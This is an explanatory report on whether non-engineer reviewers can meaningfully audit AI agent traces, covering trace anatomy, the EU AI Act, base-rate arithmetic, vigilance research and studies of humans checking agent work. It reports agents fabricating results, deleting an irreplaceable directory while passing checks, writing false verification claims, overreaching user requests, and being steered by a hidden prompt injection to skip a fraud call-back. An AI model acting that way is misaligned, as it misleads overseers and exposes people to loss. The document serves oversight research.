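# Can non-specialist reviewers meaningfully evaluate records of autonomous agent actions?

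## What an agent's record contains and what it means to review one

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as sending email, editing files, querying databases or making payments. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent told to "clear the supplier inbox" may take dozens of actions, often with nobody watching. Organisations that use agents this way depend on software to record what happens during each run. A person later reads some or all of the record to judge whether the agent did what it should have.

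The reviewer is often not an engineer. Compliance officers, internal auditors and line managers already check records as part of their jobs, so it's natural to give them the agents' records too. US hospitals, for example, are legally required to review the logs of their health-record systems. Most of these reviewers know their business and its rules well but have no training in machine learning. Whether they can tell a good run from a bad one depends on what the record contains and on what counts as a review.

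### The parts of a trace

The stored record of one agent run is called a trace, or sometimes a trajectory. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,000 simulated runs for testing automatic safety checkers. Each trace contains user requests, the agent's responses, tool calls and feedback from the environment. A tool call is an action the agent takes in another system. When an agent looks up a supplier, for example, the trace shows the name of the lookup function, the supplier number the agent entered and the file returned. The organisation's instructions, which tell the agent what to do and under which rules, come before all of this.

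*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides the record more finely. It splits every run into steps, each with a thought (text the model wrote before acting), an action, and an observation (what the environment returned). Annotators judged only the thought and the action, because the agent does not produce the observation.

Some of these parts are stronger evidence than others. Logging software captures the action and the observation, so if the trace shows a payment call with an amount and a reply from the bank's server, then the call went out and the server replied. The thought and any closing message to the user are the agent's own account. That account may be accurate, but the model can produce the sentence "I have verified the details" without having verified anything.

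Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent still passed the task's automatic check. Another agent made up a result it should have computed, and it also passed. These are silent errors, faults that cause no visible failure, so only inspection reveals them.

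The part that the system recorded also has limits. A reply of "success" shows that a server accepted a change, but not whether the change should have been made. If the agent opens an email, the trace includes the text word for word, including any false claims. The records are also long. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 failed web-research runs and found that the average run held 65,100 tokens (a token is about three quarters of an English word), including 49,100 of tool results and 15,300 of the agent's reasoning. They could count the reasoning only because they chose models that expose it. When a model's developer hides the reasoning, reviewers must infer it from the actions and their results.

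A trace can also be nested, because an agent may delegate part of its task to other agents, whose decisions and tool calls then appear inside the main record. *Annotrace* (2026), which presents a tool for labelling traces step by step, notes that commercial products such as LangSmith and Langfuse record and display traces but were not designed for structured human annotation. A reviewer can read a run in these products but has no structured way to mark a particular step as wrong and give a reason.

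### How long traces are

Several more collections report the length of their runs. *ReCast* (2026) compares successful with failed runs, *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) compares customer service with programming, and Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) deliberately gathered long failed runs for *LongRCA Bench*.

| Collection | Runs | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Simulated safety cases | 9 turns; 3,950 tokens |
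| Rahman and colleagues | Biological data analysis; software repair; terminal work | 10; 28; 33 steps (longest about 200) |
| *ReCast* | Successful; failed | 17.2; 25.9 steps |
| *TRAJDEBUG* | Airline and retail service; programming | 29.3; 119.7 steps |
| Liang and colleagues | Failed web research | 73.1 messages; 65,100 tokens |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failed runs in programming, travel planning and web tasks, among others | 156.3 steps |

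The units differ because one team counts messages and another counts whole cycles of thought, action and result. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues warn against treating length as a clean measure of difficulty. Still, 65,100 tokens is nearly 49,000 words, the length of a short novel, and would take more than three hours to read at an ordinary pace.

Reviewers of industrial workflows in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) spent 8 to 12 minutes on each run. Annotators for *Counsel* (2026) needed about 20 minutes for a customer-service run and 30 for one that involved data-analysis code, even though another model had already flagged suspected errors for them to confirm or reject. *TRAIL* (2025) used the most careful procedure of the three: a first pass of 30 to 40 minutes, then four rounds of checking at 20 minutes each, or about two hours per trace. The checkers for *TRAIL* were machine-learning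 researchers, and the reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* came from academic and industrial research. How long a compliance officer would need is unknown.

Even at 20 minutes per trace, a full-time reviewer can read only about twenty a day, and a busy agent can produce more than that in an hour. Organisations therefore filter what reviewers see, often by using alerts, which are automatic notices that an event may need human attention. Security teams have worked from alerts for decades. Analysts in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's computer systems and sorts alerts about possible attacks, are the closest existing group to experienced readers of machine records. Organisations also use summaries, which save reading time but change what the reviewer reads.

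### An invented example

The run below is invented. A manufacturer uses an agent in accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers. Company rules require a call-back before any change to a supplier's bank details. Whoever handles the change must confirm it by phoning the supplier on the number already on file. The rule exists because fraudsters pose as suppliers and send "new" account numbers.

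| Step | What the trace holds | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions: handle supplier mail, pay approved invoices, make sure of a call-back before changing bank details | Company |
| 2 | Tool call: open inbox. Result: an email in the name of Norvale Packaging with a new account number and a request to pay invoice 2291 (€48,200) by Friday | System record; an outsider wrote the email |
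| 3 | Message: the supplier's file needs an update | Agent's account |
| 4 | Tool call: look up Norvale. Result: phone number, old account number, and a field "bank verified: yes" | System record |
| 5 | Message: the bank status is verified, so the change can go ahead | Agent's account |
| 6 | Tool call: replace account number. Result: success | System record |
| 7 | Tool call: look up invoice 2291. Result: approved, matches a purchase order | System record |
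| 8 | Tool call: pay €48,200 to the account on file. Result: accepted | System record |
| 9 | Tool call: send confirmation to the sender. Result: sent | System record |
| 10 | Closing message: new bank details verified, invoice 2291 paid | Agent's account |

Every tool call worked. The thing that matters is missing: between the email and the new account number there is no phone call.

Someone who knows the business and its rules can find this without understanding what a language model is. They know the call-back rule, so they look for the phone call and see that it's missing. They will also recognise a new account combined with a deadline as a warning sign. A compliance officer may well do better here than an engineer, who sees a series of successful tool calls and an invoice that matches its purchase order.

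Knowledge of the software matters at step 4. Suppose the "bank verified" field in this company's system records a check made years ago on the old account, and changing the account number doesn't reset it. The system's administrator knows this, but a compliance officer may reasonably take the field as proof that someone checked the new account, and approve the run. Or suppose the agent had also created a call note reading "supplier phoned, details confirmed". An officer looking for evidence of the call-back would find this note. Only somebody who knows the agent's tools would object that it can write call notes but cannot make phone calls, and that no employee took part in the run.

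Some of that knowledge can be written down. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that a provider's basic compliance task is to list exhaustively the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems. An officer who had this list alongside the trace could catch the false call note too.

Working out why the agent ignored its instructions, and whether it will do so again, requires some knowledge of machine learning. Perhaps the email contained a line in white text, invisible to a human reader, stating that Norvale was pre-approved and that automated systems should skip the call. This would be a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants in material an agent will read in order to steer it. Li and colleagues include a similar case in which a hidden injection led an agent to skip verification and post an unchecked summary to a chat service. A specialist would search the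 raw email for such a line and would hesitate to accept step 5 as the cause of step 6, because the reason a model writes down may not be what produced the action. An officer without this background can still see that the agent broke the rule, but may propose the wrong fix, such as a stricter instruction, when it would be safer to add a lock in the payment system that works whatever the agent does.

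The officer in this example knows the call-back rule well but may not know what the database field means or how a planted instruction works. How much that matters depends on which faults the company's agents commit. The officer is well placed to catch a skipped control that leaves an obvious gap in the record.

### Five tests of a meaningful review

A signature under a trace proves that somebody had it open. A meaningful review requires more, and it helps to split the requirement into five tests:

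1. The reviewer finds faulty runs. The measure is the detection rate, the share of faulty runs that the reviewer marks as faulty.
2. The reviewer passes sound runs. The measure is the false-alarm rate, the share of sound runs that the reviewer marks as faulty.
3. The reviewer gives the right reason for the verdict.
4. The reviewer knows when they are unsure, and asks or escalates.
5. The reviewer can act on the finding, with enough authority and in time.

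A reviewer who rejects every trace catches all the unsafe ones without distinguishing them from the safe ones. Li and colleagues saw nearly this behaviour when they used AI models to check their 1,000 traces, about half of them unsafe. Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model, caught 89.5% of the unsafe traces, but the published figures imply that it flagged about 940 of the 1,000, including about 98% of the safe ones. LlamaGuard3-8B, a safety-filtering model, flagged about 22. It was right about most of those but missed 96% of the unsafe traces. The same arithmetic applies to a person who approves or rejects everything.

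A reviewer can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. GPT-5.4, which had the highest combined score of the general models in the same test, caught 87.1% of unsafe runs but correctly identified the source of the risk in only 33.6% of them. People have the same problem to a lesser degree. When five human reviewers audited the whole collection, they corrected 5 safe-or-unsafe verdicts and 165 of the finer labels on source, type of failure and harm.

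Finding where a run went wrong is harder still, at least in long runs. Zhang and colleagues gave failed runs to 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science, who were told that each run had failed and were given factual summaries to help them navigate. When two students labelled the same run, they agreed on which agent was at fault in 66.1% of pairs and on the exact step in 40.3%. In 38.1% of pairs, their answers were more than 20 steps apart. Annotators for Rahman and colleagues agreed much more closely, with a kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where the first one was (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Their runs were much shorter, but they also defined a mistake differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. These studies measured agreement, not accuracy, but if graduate students in computer science disagree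 as often as Zhang's did about where a 150-step run went wrong, a compliance officer's confident one-line diagnosis of such a run deserves some suspicion.

Rahman and colleagues also found that invalid actions were the most common mistakes in their runs, but mostly followed from earlier errors of reasoning and planning. A reviewer who stops at the first apparent error can therefore miss its cause. In the accounts-payable case, an officer who flags the run because €48,200 seemed a lot for packaging is right to flag it but has missed the fraudulent change of account. If the company responds by lowering the payment limit, the next such change can still go through for a smaller sum.

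Some runs have no clear answer. Zhang and colleagues had experts settle the students' disagreements and still threw out 60 of 1,200 runs for unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or weak support. If a form offers only "pass" and "fail", reviewers who are unsure have to guess. The officer who wonders what "bank verified" means can ring the administrator, but no form will fix the more worrying problem of an officer who never questions the term.

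What a reviewer can do about an error depends partly on timing. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, a median of 48 further steps followed the decisive error, and a reviewer who opens the trace after the run is too late to stop any of them. If the payment left on Friday and the officer reviews it on Monday, even a flawless diagnosis may not recover the money. It can still protect the next payment if the officer has the authority to suspend the agent or can persuade someone who does.

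### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for both the record and the people who oversee the system, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is used in a sensitive area listed in the Act's Annex III. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists eight such areas, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. AI in regulated products such as medical devices can also be high-risk, under Annex I. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk. An agent that pays a manufacturer's suppliers normally would not, so the company in the example could follow these rules voluntarily but would rarely have to.

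The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime, including events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system in use. It does not require that a non-specialist be able to read these records. *Article 14* requires the provider to supply the system so that its overseers can understand its capacities and limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, interpret that output correctly, override it and stop the system. *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. The deployer must also keep the logs under its control, generally for at least six months, and suspend use when it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

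Most of the five tests have some counterpart here. Article 14 covers detecting anomalies, interpreting output and stopping the system, and Article 26 covers authority. However, the articles don't set a detection rate or mention false alarms, and they leave "necessary" competence for others to define.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual log entries (inputs, outputs, tool calls, errors) are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI share, because many serious failures arise in delegation and in how people exercise oversight. If a manager had clicked "approve" between steps 5 and 6 of the invented run, an ordinary trace might show the click, but it would not show whether the manager had read the email.

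None of these three articles applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, did not change their wording but postponed their start to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive areas of Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products of Annex I. High-risk systems already in use before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

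Providers and deployers of AI systems in every risk class must already take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who operate and use AI on their behalf. The July amendment adds that they need not guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual.

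## What probability and attention research predict

The EU's rules call for competent overseers but do not specify how many faults a competent overseer should catch. An organisation that wants such a figure has to start from how rare the faults are. Rarity determines, by simple arithmetic, how often a flag turns out to be right. It also affects how people search, which psychologists have studied since the 1940s. The arithmetic applies directly to a compliance officer, but the psychology applies only by analogy, because the participants were mostly students, radiologists and members of the public who looked for letters, tools or tumours, and none of them read an agent's trace.

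### Four rates and one formula

Two of the four rates are familiar from the tests of a meaningful review: the detection rate, *D* (the flagged share of the faulty runs), and the false-alarm rate, *F* (the flagged share of the sound runs). The other two are new:

- The base rate, *b*, is the number of faulty runs divided by the number of all runs.
- Precision is the number of faulty runs flagged divided by the number of all runs flagged.

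Precision follows from the other three by Bayes' theorem:

precision = (*b* × *D*) / (*b* × *D* + (1 − *b*) × *F*)

The top of the fraction is the share of all runs that are faulty and flagged, and the bottom adds the share that are sound but flagged by mistake. When faults are rare, sound runs outnumber faulty ones by so much that even a small *F* can produce more false flags than true ones.

People tend to overlook how rare a condition is when they interpret a test result, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. The disease affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people who test positive outnumber sick ones by about a hundred to one.

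Axelsson's paper is about software that detects break-ins on computer networks. Axelsson assumes a small site whose machines write a million log records a day, with two intrusions a day that each touch about ten records. Grouped in tens, the records make 100,000 events, two of which are intrusions. If the software catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, the share falls to 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, the site gets 100 false alarms a day and only about 2% of alarms are real. The false-alarm rate therefore limits such a system far more than its ability to recognise attacks does. Several of the detectors whose published tests Axelsson compared had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high.

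Axelsson also expected that a security officer who found most alarms to be false would soon ignore all of them, even with time to check each one. This was conjecture, because nobody had yet tested it experimentally in computer security, and the nearest evidence came from operators of power stations, mills and ships. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) still count the base-rate problem he calculated as a primary driver of alert fatigue. They cite one large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

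The result depends heavily on what counts as one event in an agent trace. Suppose a reviewer judges single steps, wrongly objects to 1% of the sound ones, and reads runs of 30 steps. If the mistakes are independent, the reviewer will object at least once in about 26% of entirely sound runs. A company that asks for a verdict on every step should expect many more sound runs to be flagged than its reviewers' error rate per step suggests.

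### A month of 10,000 runs

A hypothetical company's agents complete 10,000 runs a month, of which 20 (0.2%) are faulty. One reviewer reads every run, detects 40% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. These rates are invented for illustration; measured rates come from experiments with people who check agents' work.

The reviewer catches 8 of the 20 faulty runs and flags 998 of the 9,980 sound ones. Someone then has to investigate all 1,006 flags, of which only 8 are correct, a precision of about 0.8%. At five minutes a run, the initial review takes 833 hours, which is more than five full-time jobs, and the research reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* needed longer than five minutes.

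An approval is also weak evidence that a run is sound. The reviewer passes 8,994 runs, of which 12 (0.13%) are faulty. The chance that a given run was faulty was 0.2% before review, so approval lowers it by only a third.

Now suppose software screens the runs first and flags 90% of the faulty runs and 2% of the sound ones (again, assumed rates). The reviewer reads only the flagged runs.

| | Reviewer alone | Filter, then reviewer |
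|---|---|---|
| Runs to read | 10,000 | about 218 |
| Faulty runs among them | 20 | 18 |
| Reading time at five minutes a run | 833 hours | 18 hours |
| Faulty runs caught | 8 | about 7 |
| Sound runs wrongly flagged | 998 | about 20 |
| Precision | 0.8% | about a quarter |

The filter makes the review feasible and the flags worth following up. It doesn't by itself raise the reviewer's detection rate, so the company finds about as many faults as before. Of the 20 faulty runs, the filter misses two and the reviewer misses another eleven. Even with a perfect filter, this reviewer would catch only 8 of the 20.

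The company could spend some of the saved time on slower reading. At 20 minutes each, the 218 runs would take 73 hours. Whether that helps depends on why the reviewer missed the faults. An officer who skimmed past a missing call-back may well notice it on a slower reading, but extra time won't correct a misunderstanding of the "bank verified" field.

### Sensitivity and the threshold

A reviewer can also catch more faults by being more suspicious, but will then flag more sound runs by mistake. Psychologists describe this tradeoff with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to raise an alarm. In this model, every run leaves the reviewer with some impression of how suspicious it is. Faulty runs look more suspicious on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written *d′* ("d-prime"), is the distance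 between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The threshold, or criterion, is the level of suspicion above which the reviewer flags a run.

In the standard version of the model both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and

*d′* = *z*(*D*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For the reviewer above, *z*(0.40) is −0.25 and *z*(0.10) is −1.28, so *d′* is about 1.03. Someone who flags runs at random has a *d′* of zero. With *d′* fixed at 1.03, a change of threshold has these effects on the same 10,000 runs:

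| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Faulty runs caught | Sound runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (flags little) | 10% | 1% | 2 | 100 | about 2% |
| As assumed | 40% | 10% | 8 | 998 | 0.8% |
| Lenient (flags a lot) | 80% | 43% | 16 | about 4,250 | 0.4% |

Telling a reviewer to "be more careful" may only move them down this table. If each flag takes 20 minutes to investigate, going from 8 catches to 16 takes nearly 1,100 extra hours, or about 136 hours for each additional fault. That time could be justified to stop fraudulent payments of €48,200, but clearly not to catch misfiled emails. Raising *d′* takes something else, such as training in what the evidence means, or better evidence.

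Many financial controls add a second reviewer. If two such reviewers worked independently and a flag from either one counted, together they would detect 64% of faulty runs and flag 19% of sound ones. But their independence is doubtful. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites earlier experiments in which a second searcher tended to miss the same targets as the first, although *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence on double reading as mixed. If two officers with the same training misread the same database field, they will both approve the same bad run.

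### What a random sample can find

Auditors often read a random sample of runs instead of all of them. If *b* is the base rate of faulty runs, a sample of *n* runs has a 1 − (1 − *b*)^*n* chance of including at least one. At a base rate of 0.2%, a 95% chance requires a sample of about 1,500 runs, which takes 125 hours to read at five minutes each.

Including a faulty run is not the same as noticing it. For a reviewer who detects 40% of faults, the chance that any one sampled run leads to a catch is 0.2% × 40%, or 0.08%. A 95% chance of at least one catch then requires about 3,740 runs and 312 hours, and the reviewer will wrongly flag some 370 sound runs along the way. (The formula treats runs as an endless stream. For a single batch of 10,000 with exactly 20 faults, the two sample sizes fall to about 1,390 and 3,480.)

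Smaller samples are more common but provide very little evidence about rare faults. A sample of 100 runs has an 18% chance of including a faulty one, and this reviewer's overall chance of catching one is less than 8%. If an auditor who never misses a fault reads 100 runs and finds none, we can be 95% confident only that the base rate is below about 3%. If the auditor detects 40% of faults, that limit rises to about 7.4%, which would be 740 faulty runs a month.

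Sampling works better when it targets groups of runs where faults cluster. Suppose 500 of the month's runs change a supplier's bank details, and half of the 20 faults are among them. The base rate in that group is 2%, so by the same formula, a sample of about 150 runs has a 95% chance of including a fault. A compliance officer is well suited to choosing these groups because the choice depends on knowing where the business can lose money. The drawback is that kinds of faults nobody anticipated stay outside the sample.

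### Rare things are easier to miss

The calculations so far assume that the reviewer's 40% rate stays the same however rare faults are. Research on visual search suggests that reviewers would do worse when faults are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images somewhat like baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

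Professionals also miss more at work when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed about as rare as usual. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer. The miss rate was 30% in normal work and 12% in the session. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a review of this line of work, suggests that rarity may account for perhaps half of the errors in cancer screening.

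Any particular kind of fault is rarer than faults in general. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search luggage. Of the 78 forbidden items, 30 each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found those items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The players were not professional screeners and nothing was at stake, but people reviewing agent records may have a similar problem. If skipped call-backs make up a tenth of the 20 faults in the invented month, the reviewer sees only two in 10,000 runs, a rate of 0.02%.

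The remedy depends on why people miss rare faults. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one, with the threshold rising by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets did not change reliably, and professionals did not differ reliably from novices. This suggests that people who see few faults can still recognise one but become more reluctant to report it.

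The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every image whether they were right, but reviewers of agent traces seldom get this feedback. Caruso and colleagues note that in some tasks where people sort items into categories without feedback, rarity has the opposite effect and people widen the category to include milder cases. Judging traces may be more like sorting than searching, so an officer who hasn't seen a real fault for weeks might start to flag harmless oddities instead of missing real faults. The pooled estimate is also probably too high, because small studies reported the largest shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

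In some of the laboratory misses, people saw the target but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) had 20 young adults look for tools among other objects. When tools appeared in 2% of displays, participants who could not change their answers missed 31% of them. Those who could press a key to reverse their previous answer missed 10%, the same as when tools appeared five times as often.

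That explanation fits a task in which people answer in under three seconds, but it fits trace review poorly because reading a run takes minutes. Chen and Howe add that letting people correct their answers did not remove the effect in harder searches. Fleck and Mitroff, however, cite a large laboratory study of radiologists that found no significant effect of rarity on accuracy. The evidence on slow, expert reading is divided, and the hospital experiment deserves the most weight because its low-prevalence readings took place during ordinary work.

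### Planting known faults

A company can estimate its reviewers' detection rate by planting faults in the review queue and measuring the share that reviewers flag. Ordinary results are not enough to work out this rate, because the company never hears about the faults that everyone missed. To plant a fault, someone takes a genuine accounts-payable trace, deletes the call-back, puts the altered trace in the queue and records whether the reviewer flags it. The company can estimate the false-alarm rate in the same way by planting runs that experts have confirmed as sound.

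Many countries already require airports to use Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag. According to Becker and colleagues, a screener who spots the threat is told immediately that it was artificial, and one whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

The estimate needs a fair number of planted faults. If a reviewer catches 8 of 20, the measured rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%. With 40 catches out of 100, it narrows to roughly 30% to 50%. But planting 100 faults in a month of 10,000 runs would raise the share of faulty runs from 0.2% to about 1.2%, and reviewers may look harder when faults are more common. If they did, the measured rate would be higher than their usual rate. Evans and colleagues avoided this by spreading their cases over nine months.

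Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies for missed rare targets, including forcing slower answers and having people search in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only remedy that raised detection was short bursts of trials with many targets and full feedback, which also raised false alarms. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that deceiving searchers with false feedback can also work, but a company that gives its own auditors false scores will soon lose their trust.

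Becker and colleagues had students search for a letter T among Ls. When 50 planted targets were scattered among 250 ordinary displays, the students found more of the ordinary targets, and false alarms stayed very low. In a further experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, they got no better at detecting Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that this was because planted targets drew people's eyes towards similar-looking items without making them inspect more of the display.

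Chen and Howe's results were less encouraging. They compared double reading with a single reader who also saw many planted targets, enough to bring the share of images with a target to 44%. Planting raised both detection and false alarms, without clear evidence of better sensitivity, and they advised against a clinical trial. Both teams used simple artificial images, so neither result establishes how planted errors would affect a compliance officer. The results do suggest taking care over which kinds of errors to plant. A team that plants only wrong payment amounts learns how well its reviewers find those, and may draw their attention away from the missing phone call.

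### Long watches and wandering minds

How many signals people miss depends on how long they have been watching, as well as on how rare the signals are. During the Second World War the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a watch, and published the results in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). For two hours, participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps, one a second, and had to report the occasional double step. They missed about one double step in six in the first half-hour and more than one in four after that.

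Later work narrowed the result. Raja Parasuraman, in *Memory Load and Event Rate Control Sensitivity Decrements in Sustained Attention* (1979), found that sensitivity fell only when events came fast and people had to compare each one with something they remembered. In other conditions, the decline mostly reflected a stricter threshold for reporting a signal. Peter Hancock, in *In Search of Vigilance* (2013), argued that the decline comes largely from the dull tasks that experimenters and designers impose on people.

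A trace also stays on the screen, so a reviewer can return to an earlier step after a lapse of attention, while a double step on Mackworth's dial was gone in a second. Reviewers must hold company rules in memory as they read, but they set their own pace. Vigilance research therefore gives reason to expect some decline over a long day of reading, but doesn't show how large it would be. A company can measure the decline by spreading planted faults through the day and comparing how many reviewers catch in the morning and in the afternoon. Ndichu and colleagues similarly define the loss of decision quality as accuracy at the start of a shift minus accuracy at a later time.

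Boredom may also explain part of the rare-target effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 members of the public search for a T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of displays. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task. Participants whose minds had wandered missed more targets, and participants reported wandering more often when targets were rare. Once the analysis accounted for wandering, target rarity added little to its predictions.

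Dewis and colleagues leave open the possibility that rarity has an effect of its own, because the competing models fitted about equally well and two decades of other work suggest that it does. They also did not assign people to daydream, so something else could have caused both the mind-wandering and the misses. If their explanation is right, though, shorter sessions and more varied work should help reviewers more than warnings about rare faults.

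### Trust in reliable machines

The clearest experiment on complacency comes from *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh. Participants, who were not pilots, steered and managed fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system watched the engine gauges and corrected problems. They had to step in when it missed one. They noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when its reliability kept changing. When they only had to watch the gauges, they caught nearly all the failures.

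Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this and later work in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it. A line manager who checks agent runs between meetings fits this description closely, and better than a full-time reviewer with no other duties does.

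Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, in *Attention and Complacency* (2000), argued that a missed failure does not prove complacency, which requires evidence that the person checked less often than the known risk justified. If a system rarely fails and other work is pressing, a sensible person checks it rarely and will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it fails. A manager who spends one minute on each run of an agent with a 0.2% fault rate may therefore be dividing the day rationally. Because the company still misses the faults, it should change the manager's workload before blaming the manager's attitude.

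Reliable automation can also erode the knowledge that a reviewer needs. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they think people do it badly, then ask people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. To judge whether the machine is working properly, people have to know what proper work looks like, and they lose that knowledge when they stop doing the work themselves. Automation also takes over the easy cases first, leaving people with the unusual and difficult ones. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which need human help least often, may need the greatest investment in training.

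Bainbridge reasoned from industrial plants and did not test the claim by experiment. It applies to only some of what compliance staff know. Someone can learn the call-back rule from the company handbook without ever phoning a supplier, but the feel for an ordinary case fades, including which suppliers change banks, how their emails usually read, and when a deadline is odd. Bainbridge also observed that the first people to supervise an automated plant are often its former manual operators, who bring skills that their successors will not have. A company that reviews its accounts-payable agent today can probably call on clerks who used to pay the invoices themselves, so its first results may look better than its results after those clerks leave.

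## Experiments with people checking AI agents' work

The invented reviewer caught 40% of faulty runs and wrongly flagged 10% of sound ones. Experiments published since 2025 have measured rates that can be compared with these. In each, researchers gave people an agent's work containing known faults and counted how many faults they found. The participants were programmers, regular users of AI agents, and members of the public, and the work ranged from a finished computer program to a single proposed action. There seems to be no such experiment with compliance officers or lawyers.

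### How many faults people find

In the most detailed experiment, *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people aged 19 to 35, all with at least basic knowledge of the programming language Python, build small programs with a coding agent. Each person did two rounds of three tasks, and in every round the agent delivered one correct program, one with a silent error, and one that visibly failed. Participants could hand in a program only after it passed a set of automatic checks. The programs with silent errors passed these checks, while the visibly failing ones did not, and a comment pointed to the problem. Participants knew from the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

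They fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors, or 39%, but the rate depended heavily on the error. One program was supposed to merge overlapping classes in a room's timetable, but it also merged classes that merely followed one another. One participant in 12 fixed it. Another program ignored refunds when it added up a member's charges, and nine in 12 fixed that. A different choice of six errors could have made the overall figure much higher or lower, so its closeness to the invented reviewer's 40% means little.

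The participants had to repair the code, which a reviewer of traces doesn't have to do. But this requirement explains few of the failures. In four cases a participant recognised the error but failed to fix it, and counting these as catches would raise the rate only to 45%. In another way their task was easier than trace review, because they could run the program on any example they liked, whereas an officer can't repeat a payment to see what happens.

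*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the review of finished runs. Its 20 participants, aged 18 to 32, used AI agents at least weekly. They watched replays of an agent doing office tasks, such as screening CVs or filing customer reviews, and judged whether it had succeeded. With an ordinary chat view, which showed a checklist of steps and the final output, participants judged correctly in 7 of 23 sessions (30%). Every run contained an error, so the study could not measure how often participants would wrongly reject a successful run.

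In two of the four tasks, the error was in the instructions. One prompt mixed up two groups of news articles, and the agent followed it, posting the irrelevant ones to the team's chat channel. Only one of six participants with the chat view noticed. A reviewer who compares the agent's actions only with its instructions would pass this run, because catching the error requires knowing what the company wanted.

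The best figures for laypeople come from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In the study, 113 US adults who did not work in the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's requests and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group of 34 participants, who had to allow or deny every action, blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions and 5.9% of the necessary ones.

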